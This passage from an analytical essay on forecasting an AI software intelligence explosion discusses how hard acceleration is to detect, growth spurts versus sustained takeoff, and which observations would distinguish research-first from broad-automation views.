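| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
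| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer still has most of the time left. But if it comes in doublings, the observer can't be sure until progress is already about ten times its starting speed.

If each improvement is small, the observer needs to see approximately (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3) of them. Here z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and ℓ is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement multiplies software quality. For 1% improvements, ℓ is 0.0039, so the observer needs about 129. The two possible paths diverge further with every improvement, so the total evidence grows as the cube of the number observed. Halving ℓ therefore multiplies the number needed by only about 1.6.

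Real evaluators would do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that evaluators who didn't know the initial pace would also need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. Evaluators also see papers and new models, which are hard to count, instead of individual improvements. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results and withdrew three the next day because of an error.

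Even an observer who knows that progress is accelerating can't predict precisely when it will end. Suppose improvements come in doublings and a government needs twelve months to prepare. To have a 95% chance of finishing in time, it must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would already be late.

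Takeoff can still be slow if r is above 1. Li and colleagues also calculated the time to the singularity for a wide range of r, similar to Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision. If r is above 1, the median is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of it taking more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The slowest accelerations are also the hardest to detect.

These figures come from an idealised equation that assumes constant returns and no shortage of computing power or data, and Li and colleagues don't offer them as forecasts. They are still a good reason not to rely only on the curve of AI progress. An evaluator who also knows how much research AI is doing and how a company uses its chips has evidence that the observer in this model lacks.

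### Growth spurts that look like takeoff

AI progress has already accelerated once without clear signs of a self-sustaining loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Progress on the ECI sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% that October.

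Epoch AI connects the acceleration in the ECI mainly with reasoning models, which companies train with much more reinforcement learning. Claude Code came out ten months after the acceleration began, so AI doing AI research is unlikely to have been the original cause.

Kokotajlo argued in December 2025 that such a boost might be temporary. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the rest stays the same, it makes up about half of the total after two years. From then on, it can't keep growing tenfold a year unless the whole budget grows nearly as fast.

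He had thought a slowdown was likely, but it had not appeared by August 2026, when the AI Futures Project put growth in the ECI at 15 points a year. Epoch AI had found steady growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. So progress sped up once and then held steady, whereas in a self-sustaining acceleration it would keep speeding up.

One unusually strong model can also look like a takeoff. In Anthropic's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the company's long-term trend. After correcting for that, the AI Futures Project estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's simple forecast uses a doubling time of five months. Using two months instead would bring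 automated coding forward by more than a year.

Evaluators need to know what caused a speedup to tell whether it is a spurt or a takeoff. If one stage of training produced most of the gain, they should check how much further that stage can grow. They should be more concerned if doubling times keep getting shorter after the first source of improvement runs out.

### Which prediction about order has done better

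On the research-first view, AI companies will automate much of their own work before AI changes most other jobs. Erdil and Barnett predicted widespread disruption at work before AI could fully take over research.

So far, events have followed the research-first order more closely. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Total employment has changed little, though demand for beginners and freelancers shows signs of weakening. The AI Futures Project titled the early 2026 part of its scenario "Coding Automation" and later judged that part accurate.

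This counts against a simple version of the broad view, in which AI visibly transforms ordinary work before it makes much difference to AI research. It doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett's argument, because people still do essential parts of the research. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own measure. Wiblin points out that coding takes up less of researchers' time as AI automates it, and that the messier tasks could take many years longer to automate. If AI replaces large numbers of office workers during those years, Erdil and Barnett will have been right about the order.

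Coding is also ordinary paid work, and customers have bought AI faster than Erdil expected. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, within the range he expected the leading companies to reach in 2028 or 2029. This is evidence of demand outside AI companies, though that demand has not yet had much effect on total employment.

The research-first forecasts haven't been entirely accurate either. The AI Futures Project estimates that events are moving at about 70–90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. AI's effect on the speed of research is further behind the forecast than most other measures, partly because the forecasters now think they set its starting level too high. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

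### Observations that would separate the two views

Further growth in AI-written code won't settle the disagreement, because both views predict it. These observations would be more informative:

| What to observe | Would support the research-first view | Would support the broad view |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress, after subtracting gains from extra computing | Keeps accelerating over several generations of models | Slows again because experiments need more chips |
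| Code changes that AI both writes and reviews | Become the norm, and models improve much faster | Become the norm, but models improve little faster |
| Open-ended research | AI matches experts while most office jobs still need people | AI still needs experts after it can do most office jobs |
| Hiring and pay | Change little until AI leads most AI research | Fall in many occupations while people still direct AI research |
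| Growth in AI companies' use of chips | Mostly for their own research | Mostly for customers doing other work |

Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra suggested the second measure. It is more useful than the share of code AI writes because it shows whether people still check the work. It is much more informative when combined with the pace of progress. If AI writes and reviews nearly all the code but models improve only slightly faster than before, something other than coding is limiting research.

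The first observation is the most direct test of a software intelligence explosion, but no leading company has held its computing power constant. Evaluators could approximate the test by comparing periods when a company's supply of chips grew at different rates. If software progress slowed whenever chip growth slowed, even with many more AI researchers at work, that would support the broad view. If software progress kept accelerating despite slower chip growth, governments should not wait for job losses before acting on the risks from automated research.
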